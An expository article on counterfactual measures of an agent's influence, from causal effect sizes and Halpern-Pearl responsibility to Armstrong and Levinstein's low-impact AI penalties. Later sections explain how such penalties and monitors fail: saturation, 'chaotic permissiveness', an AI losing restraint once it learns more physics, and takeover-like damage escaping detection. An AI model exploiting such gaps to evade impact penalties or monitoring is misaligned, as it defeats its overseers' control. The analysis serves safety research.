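# Counterfactual measures of an agent's influence on the world

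## What must a measure of an agent's influence specify?

A counterfactual measure of influence is a rule for calculating how different the future is because a particular agent is in it. The agent may be a person, a company, a robot or a program. The measure is counterfactual because it involves a comparison with something that did not happen, usually the course events would have taken if the agent had been absent or had done nothing. Such rules come from causal statistics, information theory and research on AI safety. Different rules often produce different results, and for some rules the results are useless even in ordinary cases.

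### What people want the number for

Some researchers want a measure of influence for a theory of agency. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) take an agent to be, at minimum, something that its past observations influence and that acts to influence its future observations. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both influences are above zero. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent more strictly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

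Others want to attribute responsibility. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, assign each contributor to an outcome a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. They distinguish this from blame, which depends on what the contributor knew. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

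Most of the recent proposals for influence measures are meant to limit AI systems whose goals are imperfect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room holds too many other breakable things to list. With an impact penalty, the designer instead subtracts an influence measure from the task reward, so that any large change reduces the agent's reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that this should help because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to everything the designer forgot to mention.

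Monitoring is a related use. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) want to measure power so that they can recognise an AI system that is amassing it and track how much power people keep as AI agents spread through their institutions.

### Three choices

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) splits an impact penalty into a baseline and a measure of deviation from that baseline. The choice of which features of the world count is often implicit in the deviation measure, but it helps to treat it as a third component.

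A measure of influence needs a baseline, something that stands in for the agent's absence, so that there is a difference to measure. The baseline might be a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, a world in which the agent does nothing for one time step (a "no-op"), or some standard way of acting, which plays the role of a placebo in a drug trial.

The outcome description is the list of features on which the two futures are compared. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if described by the position of its blades but not at all if described as "a fan, running". In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose coarse-graining, or treating two worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Their sample variables include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai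 stock exchange, and they think a very capable system would need millions or billions of them. Even measures that appear to avoid such choices depend on them. Empowerment, for instance, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into future states, and its definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects the components of the state the agent seeks to control.

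The deviation measure turns the difference into a number. Suppose the vase is whole in the baseline future and broken in the actual one. That could count as 1, because something differs. It could count as the rise in the probability of breakage, or as the number of later situations that have become impossible. Most of the named families of measures part company here:

- Causal effect sizes report the change in one chosen outcome, and comparisons of whole worlds extend the idea to everything at once.
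- Optimisation power asks how high the result stands in the agent's own order of preference.
- Reachability measures look at how surely and how soon one state leads to another under the best course of action, and attainable utility looks at how well the agent could serve each of a list of goals.
- Empowerment counts bits of possible control, while measures of power to attain goals ask how likely the agent would be to get each thing it might want.

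Computing any of these measures also requires a way to forecast. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, include a prediction model as part of the problem, because an agent's acts will affect even sensibly chosen features through chaotic processes such as the weather. They conclude that a usable measure has to be based on predictable effects.

### The table world

A room with one vase is enough to test all this. The vase is on a table in state T, on a shelf in state S, and broken in state B. From T, the agent can do nothing, move the vase to the shelf, or smash it. From S, it can do nothing or move the vase back to the table. B is permanent. The room changes only when the agent changes it, so if the agent does nothing in T, the room stays in T.

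This table world is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The history before the present state makes no further difference. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

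Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a number between 0 and 1. The value function of a policy π gives the expected discounted total from a state onwards,

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) gives the corresponding total when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. An asterisk marks the best available policy.

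Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that begins with the vase on the shelf, and γ is 0.9. Staying in S is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From T the best plan is to shelve the vase at once and leave it there, so V*(T) is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Q-values in T are 9 for shelving, 8.1 for doing nothing (the same plan, one step late) and 0 for smashing, so compared with shelving, doing nothing loses 0.9 and smashing loses all 9.

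An influence measure must compare the effects of actions, and records of what happened can mislead about those effects. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with sailors and scurvy. The conditional probability P(healthy | fruit) describes the sailors who happened to eat fruit, who may have been officers with better food and housing anyway. The interventional probability P(healthy | do(fruit)) describes what would happen if someone required every sailor to eat fruit. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. An influence measure needs interventional probabilities, with the agent's action as the variable that is set.

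*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines the last two quantities needed, entropy and mutual information, which come from information theory. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the agent in T tosses a fair coin to decide between doing nothing and smashing the vase, its action and the next state share 1 bit. If the agent is certain to smash the vase, the vase still breaks, but the action and the next state share 0 bits because observing the action gives no new information.

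### Exercised and available influence

Exercised influence is the difference that an agent's actual behaviour makes, and available influence is the difference it could make by choosing other actions. An agent that stands in T and never touches the vase has no exercised influence compared with a no-op baseline, but it has available influence because it could smash the vase at any moment. Abel and colleagues compare a car with a full tank to the same car with an empty one. The car with the full tank can bring about more outcomes, whether or not anybody drives it.

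Influence that an agent has available but does not exercise can matter for safety. Amodei and colleagues would want their cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronics, even if the robot does not plan to use the water inside. A measure of exercised influence would stay near zero until the water spilled.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, when both kinds of influence are measured in bits, the information an agent's realised behaviour sends into the future can never exceed its empowerment. This is because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent might behave, and its realised behaviour is one of them. The two can also move in opposite directions over time. Smashing the vase is the most drastic act possible in the table world, and it leaves the agent in B, where no further act changes anything. A monitor that tracked only available influence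 would show a drop when the damage happened.

### Influence, benefit and harm

None of this settles whether the difference an agent makes is good. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments that have the same causal effect on recovery, though only one harms patients. Half of those with the disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it. Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Treatment 1 does this through a benefit of 30 percentage points and no harm, while treatment 2 combines a benefit of 40 points with a harm of 10.

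To tell the treatments apart, Richens and colleagues need the recovery rates, the patient's own preferences, a causal model detailed enough to infer what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, and a default action for comparison. The choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harm. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is tipping, but merely fails to benefit the waiter if the default is not tipping.

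Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. This casts doubt on the hope of many designers of impact penalties, who wanted to avoid questions of value because a general notion of "small change" looked easier to write down than human preferences. The host, Daniel Filan, had compared a butterfly whose wingbeat alters all the weather a year later with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change a great deal, and it is hard to explain why only the second should count without mentioning what people care about. Krakovna suggested including preferences openly, through the features that the measure tracks or the weights on them. That seems right, and it means that choosing an outcome description is partly a moral judgment.

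### Two ways to be trivial

A measure can satisfy every formal requirement and still be useless. A saturated measure gives every action about the same high score, so it does not distinguish between actions. A vacuous measure gives zero, or nearly zero, to an agent that plainly makes a difference. In the table world, changing only the outcome description can produce either problem. In this example, the baseline is a room that the agent never entered, the starting state is T, and an act scores 1 if the description one step later differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise.

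| Features that count | Do nothing | Shelve | Smash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of every air molecule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Where the vase is, and whether it is whole | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the vase is whole | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of the vase or its fragments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every action counts as influence in the top row, because even an agent that stands still stirs the air, and no action counts in the bottom row. The two middle rows both distinguish between actions, but only one of them counts moving a vase to a shelf as influence.

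In Naiff and Goel's example of saturation, someone lifts a finger, the disturbance eventually changes the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born. If every such difference counts in full, lifting a finger scores as high as starting a war. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for their approach, because every action or inaction has some effect on all possible futures.

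If a candidate wins an election 11–0, removing any one vote doesn't change the winner. A measure that compares the actual result with the result without one voter, holding the other ten votes fixed, therefore gives each voter zero, even though the eleven together decided the election. Chockler and Halpern fix this by counting how many other votes would have to change before the voter's own vote became decisive. If that number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). At 11–0, five others would have to switch, so each voter gets 1/6. At 1001–0, each gets 1/501.

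## How large is an agent's causal effect on a chosen outcome?

The simplest influence measure takes one outcome and reports how far an action moves it on average. If Y is the outcome and a and b are two actions, the average causal effect of a compared with b is

ACE = E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | do(b)].

E is the expected value, and do(a) marks an intervention, as in the sailors and fruit example. In the table world, let Y be 1 if the vase is whole one step later and 0 otherwise. From T, doing nothing gives Y = 1 and smashing gives Y = 0, so smashing has an effect of −1. Shelving has an effect of 0, because the vase stays whole either way. If a thick carpet meant that a blow broke the vase only 60% of the time, smashing would have an effect of −0.6.

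The result is in the same units as the outcome. An effect on spending is in dollars and an effect on survival is a change in probability, so people can judge whether the effect is large. The formula does not include how often the agent takes the action, so smashing gets −1 whether the agent does it every day or has never done it.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent holds $100 of someone's savings and can either keep it or bet it, double or nothing, on a fair coin toss. The expected amount is $100 either way, so the average causal effect of betting is 0, even though the bet leaves the owner with either nothing or $200. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) make the general objection that a difference in means does not capture changes in the spread or shape of a distribution. A designer could add the spread as a second outcome, but only if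 they anticipate the need for it.

An action's effects on an outcome can also cancel each other. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, recall a standard example in which a contraceptive pill directly raises a woman's risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects are equal in size, the pill's average effect on thrombosis is 0. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, separates the two by holding the intermediate variable fixed, which works only if the analyst knows which variable that is. With pregnancy fixed, the pill raises the risk, and Pearl calls this increase the controlled direct effect.

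Effects cancel completely for a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. This rule is called "exclusive or" and written Y = X ⊕ Z, where Y is the lamp and X and Z are the switches. Suppose each switch is up or down with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Every flick of the lower switch changes the lamp, but the switch's average causal effect is 0 because the lamp is on half the time whether someone sets that switch to "up" or "down".

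### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues wanted a measure that would give such a switch a positive score. They work with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes the distribution of Y even when every other variable stays fixed. They propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow or a set of arrows:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows must still be consistent with the data.
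- If X → Y is the whole graph, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information I(X;Y).
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least as large as the information that X and Y share when an observer already knows Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

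They do not claim that every reasonable measure must obey all five. The average causal effect fails the first because it gives the lower switch 0, even though removing that switch's arrow from the graph would leave no explanation for why the lamp follows the switch whenever the upper one stays put.

Their own measure satisfies all the postulates. It treats an arrow as a wire that carries the value of X to Y. Imagine that a saboteur cuts the wire and feeds the loose end with random values, which have the same frequencies as X but no connection to the real X. The strength of the arrow is the gap between the original distribution P and the distribution after the cut. Janzing and colleagues measure the gap by relative entropy,

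D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ [P(v) / Q(v)],

which is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. It is 0 only if the distributions are the same. If Y has one other direct cause, Z, the strength of the arrow from X works out as

C(X→Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ].

One of their examples is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to have it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The strength of the arrow is the difference between infection rates when patients get what they chose and when doses are given out at random.

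The mutual information between the lower switch and the lamp is 0, because the position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. Before the cut, the two switches together determine the lamp's state, so the numerator P(y | x, z) is 1 for every outcome that occurs. After the cut, a random signal replaces the lower switch's input to the lamp and the lamp is on half the time, so the denominator is 1/2. The ratio is therefore 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives the arrow from the lower switch to the lamp a strength of 1 bit.

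Suppose that a resident at the bottom of the stairs always matches the position of the upper switch. The lamp never comes on, so its state shares no information with anything, and an observer who had only the record would see no sign that the resident mattered. But cutting the resident's wire would leave the lamp on half the time, so the strength of the arrow is still 1 bit. The same problem arises for any agent whose job is to keep something steady. A perfect thermostat would produce a flat temperature record, and a measure based on correlations with that record would assign the thermostat no influence.

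Using the measure requires knowing what the lamp would do in combinations that never occur. Janzing and colleagues note that no amount of observation can provide this knowledge. It has to come from an experiment or a trusted model of the mechanism.

The total also depends on the number of variables in the graph. If n other variables are each a copy of one fair coin toss, the arrows from the coin have a joint strength of n bits. An agent that tosses a coin to decide what happens to the vase would therefore get a higher score if the modeller also included variables for the flowers, the water and the tablecloth.

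Schamberg and colleagues raise a different objection. If the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel exactly, taking it doesn't change the risk, yet the fifth postulate requires the arrows involved to have positive joint strength. They are right that this makes causal strength unsuitable as a measure of net effect. It could still suit an investigator who wants to find out which parts of a system have effects, including effects that cancel out.

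### Agents that never vary

In the table world, the graph is a single arrow from the agent's action to the vase's next state, so the arrow's strength is the mutual information between the two. From T, each of the three actions leads to a different state, so the strength equals the entropy of the agent's choice of action.

| How the agent acts in T | Average effect on "vase whole", compared with doing nothing | Causal strength, in bits |
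|---|---|---|
| Always does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always smashes | −1 | 0 |
| Smashes 99 times in 100, otherwise does nothing | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| Tosses a fair coin between doing nothing and smashing | −0.5 | 1 |
| Picks one of the three actions at random | −0.33 | 1.58 |

Causal strength is a vacuous measure for an agent that always takes the same action. The measure replaces the agent's action with one drawn at random from the agent's own policy, so if the agent always smashes the vase, the replacement is another smash. That agent therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that never touches the vase. The agent that picks at random gets the highest score in the table, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, although it does a third as much damage as the agent that always smashes the vase.

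Schamberg and colleagues show the same thing with a lottery. Winning changes a person's monthly spending a great deal, so the average causal effect of winning is large. But the mutual information between winning and spending is almost zero, because it cannot exceed the entropy of winning and hardly anybody wins. They describe the first as the effect of *winning* the lottery and the second as the effect of *the lottery*. Mutual information has a serious defect as a measure for monitoring agents, because a capable agent with a settled goal will often do the same thing whenever it meets the same situation, and the more consistently it acts, the lower it will score.

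One repair is to measure influence without using the agent's actual habits. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information a measure of factual influence and contrast it with potential influence, the most information that the same mechanism could carry under any pattern of inputs (its channel capacity). They prefer the factual version, partly because data on rare inputs are sparse. Gao, Kannan and colleagues prefer the potential version in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016). They imagine a city where smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer but hardly anybody smokes. Smoking has little factual influence on cancer in that city but very high potential influence.

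Factual influence differs from exercised influence, although the name suggests they are the same. The smashing agent exercises its influence on every occasion, yet its factual influence is 0. Potential influence avoids this score, but only because it measures something closer to available influence.

A simpler version of the repair assumes that the agent picks every action equally often. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this to detect whether a learning agent controls a given object in its present state, so that the score does not depend on the agent's current policy. In the table world, every agent standing in T would then get 1.58 bits, whatever it went on to do. The score also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list contains five ways to smash the vase instead of one, a uniform choice among the seven actions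 leads to B five times in seven, and the score falls to 1.15 bits, although the agent can reach the same states as before. This sensitivity to repeated entries violates one of Gao and colleagues' axioms, and they choose channel capacity partly because it avoids the problem.

### Scoring one action at a time

Schamberg and colleagues take another route and score each value of the cause separately. Their specific total effect of an action x on an outcome Y is

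STE(x→Y) = D( P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σₓ′ P(x′) P(Y | do(x′)) ).

The first distribution describes what happens if somebody forces the action x, and the second describes what happens if the action varies as it normally would. The measure quantifies how much forcing x would, in their words, "change the course of nature for Y".

If an agent smashes the vase one time in a hundred and otherwise does nothing, the specific effect of smashing is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and that of doing nothing is about 0.01 bits. The average, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is 0.08 bits, the same as its causal strength. The specific effect can therefore identify a rare, drastic act that the average obscures. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018) develops a related measure for the same purpose in time series.

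The specific effect can also register an action that only makes the outcome less predictable. In one example from Schamberg and colleagues, a first cause normally sets the probability of an outcome to either 10% or 90%. A second cause, active one time in ten, overrides the first and sets the probability to 50%. Given the first cause, the specific effect of the second when active is about half a bit. Its average causal effect is 0, because the first cause is equally likely to take either value and the average probability is therefore 50% with or without the override.

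The specific effect is still 0 for an agent that always smashes the vase, because forcing it to smash doesn't change what it would normally do. Schamberg and colleagues give an example where this seems reasonable. A message passes from X to Z to Y, and Z almost always relays it faithfully. Given what X sent, the effect of Z is close to zero when Z relays the message and very large when Z alters it. They comment that a faithful relay only continues a chain reaction that X began. That may be a fair way to divide credit between a messenger and a sender, but if the message is an order to smash the vase, the relay's action still helps to break it.

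*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses nearly the same formula in training agents. It scores an action by the relative entropy between the next-state distribution after that action and the one under the agent's policy. The proof that an action with a zero score has no effect relies on the two distributions being equal for every policy. Equality under the agent's own policy would not be enough, as the smashing agent shows.

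Using a no-op as a fixed baseline would remove the dependence on the agent's habits, but it would make the score for smashing a vase infinite. Relative entropy is infinite when an action produces an outcome that the baseline rules out, and in the table world a vase never breaks by itself. If vases broke by accident one time in a thousand, smashing one would score about 10 bits, and at one time in a million it would score about 20. The vase is just as broken in both cases, so the score mostly measures how rarely vases break by accident.

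### When something else would have done it anyway

An agent can smash a vase and still have an average causal effect of 0 on whether the vase stays whole. This happens if a machine would smash the vase whenever the agent doesn't, because the expected value of "vase whole" is then 0 with or without the agent. Philosophers call this overdetermination, or pre-emption when one cause acts before the other can. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, gives a legal example in which fire A burns down a house that fire B would have burned down shortly afterwards. Many juries would call fire A the cause, although the house would have burned down without it.

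Causal strength can also miss a group's influence entirely when it is measured one member at a time. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender who transmits one bit as an odd number of identical copies, each on its own wire, to a receiver who goes by the majority. Cutting a wire replaces its copy with a random bit. With eleven copies, cutting any five wires changes nothing because six correct copies remain, so each wire alone has a strength of 0. Any six wires together have a strength of only about 0.02 bits, since the receiver goes wrong only if all six random replacements are wrong. All eleven together have a strength of 1 bit.

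Schamberg and Coleman distinguish questions that bear on this. "Does dieting affect body weight?" is about averages. "Did eating salad cause me to lose weight?" is about a single event that has already happened. Halpern and Pearl address questions like the second with a theory of actual causation. They describe the situation by structural equations, one for each variable, which fix its value given the values of the others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

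1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. In some permitted variation of the circumstances, the outcome depends on the event. The variation must not interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of a fire if dropping the match is enough.

The main difficulty is deciding which variations to permit. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the rule so that, when testing a possible cause, the analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. For the vase, the model needs variables for whether the agent strikes, whether the machine is armed, whether each blow lands, and whether the vase breaks. In fact, the agent's blow landed and the machine's did not. If we hold fixed that the machine's blow did not land and suppose that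 the agent had not struck, neither blow lands and the vase survives, so the agent's strike is an actual cause. If the machine had not been armed, the agent's blow would still have landed, and no permitted change would save the vase, so the machine is not a cause.

The result is different if the agent and the machine strike at the same moment, each hard enough to break the vase. Under Halpern's version, neither blow alone is a cause, because the other one actually landed. The two blows together are the cause, and each is part of it. By the same reasoning, any six votes in an 11–0 vote are together a cause of the victory.

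Chockler and Halpern turn this all-or-nothing verdict into a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change before a voter's own vote decides the outcome. Each voter in the 11–0 election therefore scored 1/6. In a 6–5 election N is 0, so each of the six winning voters scores 1. The score also reflects redundancy, since a component that scores 1/3 has two backups. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to test fault tolerance, because no single component in a fault-tolerant system should have a high score.

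Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the average of an agent's responsibility over the situations that the agent considers possible. In their example, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely. In one, the bottle is already broken, and her responsibility would be 0. In another, her friend Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, and her responsibility would be 1/2. In the other two, where her rock hits first or Billy does not throw, it would be 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 5/8.

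### What the reply costs

These scores depend heavily on how the modeller describes the event. In a coarse model of the vase, which records only who struck and whether the vase broke, the agent's responsibility is 1/2, because the agent's strike matters only if the analyst first disarms the machine. The score rises to 1 if the model adds variables for whose blow landed. It drops back to 1/2 if the model also rules out, as unrealistic, the case in which an armed and accurate machine fails to hit an intact vase. Chockler and Halpern report the same three results for Suzy and Billy. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as a merit, because it focuses debate on which model best represents the facts, which lawyers argue about anyway. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that it makes judgments of actual causation subjective. That may be tolerable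 in a courtroom, where both sides can contest the model, but it is more awkward for an automatic penalty, which one designer's choice of variables can double.

The definition of actual causation is also unsettled. Halpern and Pearl have revised their account several times in response to counterexamples, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one and aims only to show that his is useful. Causation is also hard to compute. Under the original definition, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values, so no known method stays fast as models grow. Finding a degree of responsibility requires solving several problems of this kind.

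In large groups the score drops back almost to zero, because each voter's responsibility shrinks as the margin of victory grows. The scores also do not add up to a fixed total. The combined score of the winning voters is 6 in a 6–5 vote and 11/6 in an 11–0 vote.

The responsibility score does not depend on the size of the outcome. An agent solely responsible for breaking a vase gets 1, and so does one solely responsible for flooding a city. A designer could multiply responsibility by the value of what was lost, but the product would still not measure the difference the agent made. With the machine armed in the corner, the vase breaks whether the agent is there or not, and someone deciding whether to remove the agent to save the vase needs to know that. For that decision, the average causal effect of 0 is correct and a responsibility of 1 is misleading. Both measures have unwelcome consequences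 as the basis of an impact penalty. A penalty on the average causal effect would not penalize the agent for smashing a vase that was about to break anyway, while a penalty on responsibility, under the finer model, would penalize it fully.

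## What goes wrong when whole worlds with and without the agent are compared?

Measuring an agent's causal effect on one chosen outcome, such as whether a robot breaks a vase, leaves out its effects on other outcomes, such as damage to the carpet. Comparing the whole future with the agent to the whole future without it includes every outcome, but the two futures differ after almost any action. Each way of fixing this problem requires someone to decide again which differences count.

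### Every act disturbs everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the physical problem in a 2016 talk published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He imagines a robot that must fill a cauldron while changing as little else as possible, and is penalised for each variable in its model of the world that an action disturbs. This works while the model is small. But the robot may then learn Newton's law of gravitation, under which every particle pulls on every other. Yudkowsky notes that his hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. With gravity in the model, every action disturbs every particle that its influence has time to reach, so all actions carry the same penalty and the penalty no longer affects what the robot does.

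Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on a site Yudkowsky helped create, adds that testing might not reveal this problem. The robot would behave well while its model was crude and lose its restraint only after learning more physics, when it might be too capable for anyone to shut down.

Measuring how far things move, instead of counting them, deals with the moon. If x_i is the position of particle i, a is the action and ∅ is doing nothing, the penalty becomes

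Σᵢ ‖x_i^a − x_i^∅‖.

The moon's tiny displacement now adds almost nothing to the penalty, but the weather adds a great deal. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state soon grow into large ones. A year after the robot lifts the bucket, the air molecules are all in different places from where they would otherwise have been. The penalty for disturbing the atmosphere is then already close to its maximum, so rearranging the atmosphere to suit the robot's goal adds little more. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that turns the carbon dioxide in the air into diamond-like structures, on the grounds that those atoms would have moved anyway. Arbital calls this problem "chaotic permissiveness".

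### The AI on and the AI off

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probability distributions over futures with and without the AI, since nobody knows exactly what either future would contain. They send the AI's "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives the AI's absence a definite probability. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. Absence could be defined in other ways, but this definition allows X to be almost certain. The designers can still compare P(world | X) with P(world | ¬X), because conditional probabilities do not depend on how likely the condition is. They also seal the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it is on and react to that. The AI then maximises u − μR, where u is a bounded score for its task, R is the gap between the two distributions, and μ is the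 weight of the penalty.

The gap between the two worlds is hard to measure. An obvious choice is total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. In the table world, suppose the vase stays on the table if the agent is off. If the agent is on and smashes the vase, one distribution has all its probability on T and the other has all of it on B, so the distance is 1. If the agent moves the vase to the shelf, the distance is also 1. An exact comparison of states therefore can't distinguish moving a vase from destroying it. Doing nothing scores 0, but only because the table world leaves out the air, which even an idle agent disturbs.

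The relative entropy between the distributions over worlds with and without the AI is infinite whatever the AI does, as it was for smashing a vase compared with a no-op. This is because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is on, and the event X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking for a bounded measure instead and leave open whether one would work.

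A bounded measure may give every action the maximum score instead of an infinite one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, is always finite, but it equals its maximum of 1 bit whenever the distributions do not overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) describes the same problem in training programs to generate images. Its example is two parallel lines a distance θ apart, with a point drawn at random from each. Unless the lines coincide, relative entropy is infinite and both total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are at their maximum, however close the lines are.

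They recommend the earth mover's distance. If probability is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the parallel lines, the distance is θ. In the table world, it depends on how far apart the designer sets the states. The designer could get sensible scores by setting the shelf 1 unit from the table and a broken vase 100 units away, so that shelving the vase scores 1 and smashing it scores 100.

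### Sorting worlds into cells

Stuart Armstrong had described the lack of overlap in an earlier post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. Almost any fully described world has a probability near zero in one of the two distributions, depending on whether the AI is in it. He proposed coarse-graining as a remedy, with test variables that included ticket prices for travelling circuses and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries. In the later paper, V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in world w. All worlds with the same list form one cell, and the penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any cell:

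R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

Armstrong and Levinstein leave out variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is on. This excludes the AI's own electricity consumption, but not the consumption of a much larger area if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. The remaining variables can be defined loosely. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signals on a particular wire, because the aim is to have so many variables that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this growth as a strength, because it should make loopholes harder to find.

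The growth is also a serious weakness of the formula, although they don't mention it. Suppose that with the AI off, the future is equally likely to fall into any of N cells, and that with the AI on, it is equally likely to fall into any of N *other* cells, so that no future is possible in both cases. Each cell has probability 1/N in one case and 0 in the other. Yet R is only 1/N, because it is the largest difference in any single cell's probability and leaves out all the other differences. Waggoner (2014), in *ℓ_p Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions*, proves more generally that two distributions that spread their probability thinly are close by this measure, called the maximum norm, even if they do not overlap at all.

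The description of the table world could also include the results of 20 fair coin tosses in the next room, which the agent does not influence. There would then be 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely cells with the vase on the table and as many with the vase broken. Smashing the vase scored 1 when the vase was the only variable, but it would now score about 0.000001. With a million such variables, the score would be practically zero, making the measure vacuous.

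Raising μ to compensate would not help, because an AI that only doubles the probability of one cell, from 1/N to 2/N, gets the same score as an AI that replaces every possible future. The formula does give a score near 1 to an AI that forces the future into a single cell, as a takeover might. But this means the formula detects narrow futures, and an AI could do terrible damage while leaving the details of the outcome uncertain.

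Other ways of combining the differences also have problems. The sum of squared differences is a bounded measure of the general type that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, but for the two sets of N cells it is 2/N, which also shrinks towards zero. Total variation stays at 1 in that case, but it is too sensitive to small effects. If the AI shifts many independent yes-or-no variables from a 50% chance to a 51% chance, the total variation distance is about 0.08 with 100 variables and almost exactly 1 with a million.

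A designer could instead compare the variables one at a time and report the largest change. Smashing the vase would then score 1 regardless of the coins. This seems to me the most natural repair, but it misses changes in how variables combine.

An agent that made the staircase lamp's two switches always match would keep the lamp permanently dark, but each switch would still be up half the time. So the agent would score 0 if the lamp itself were not on the list.

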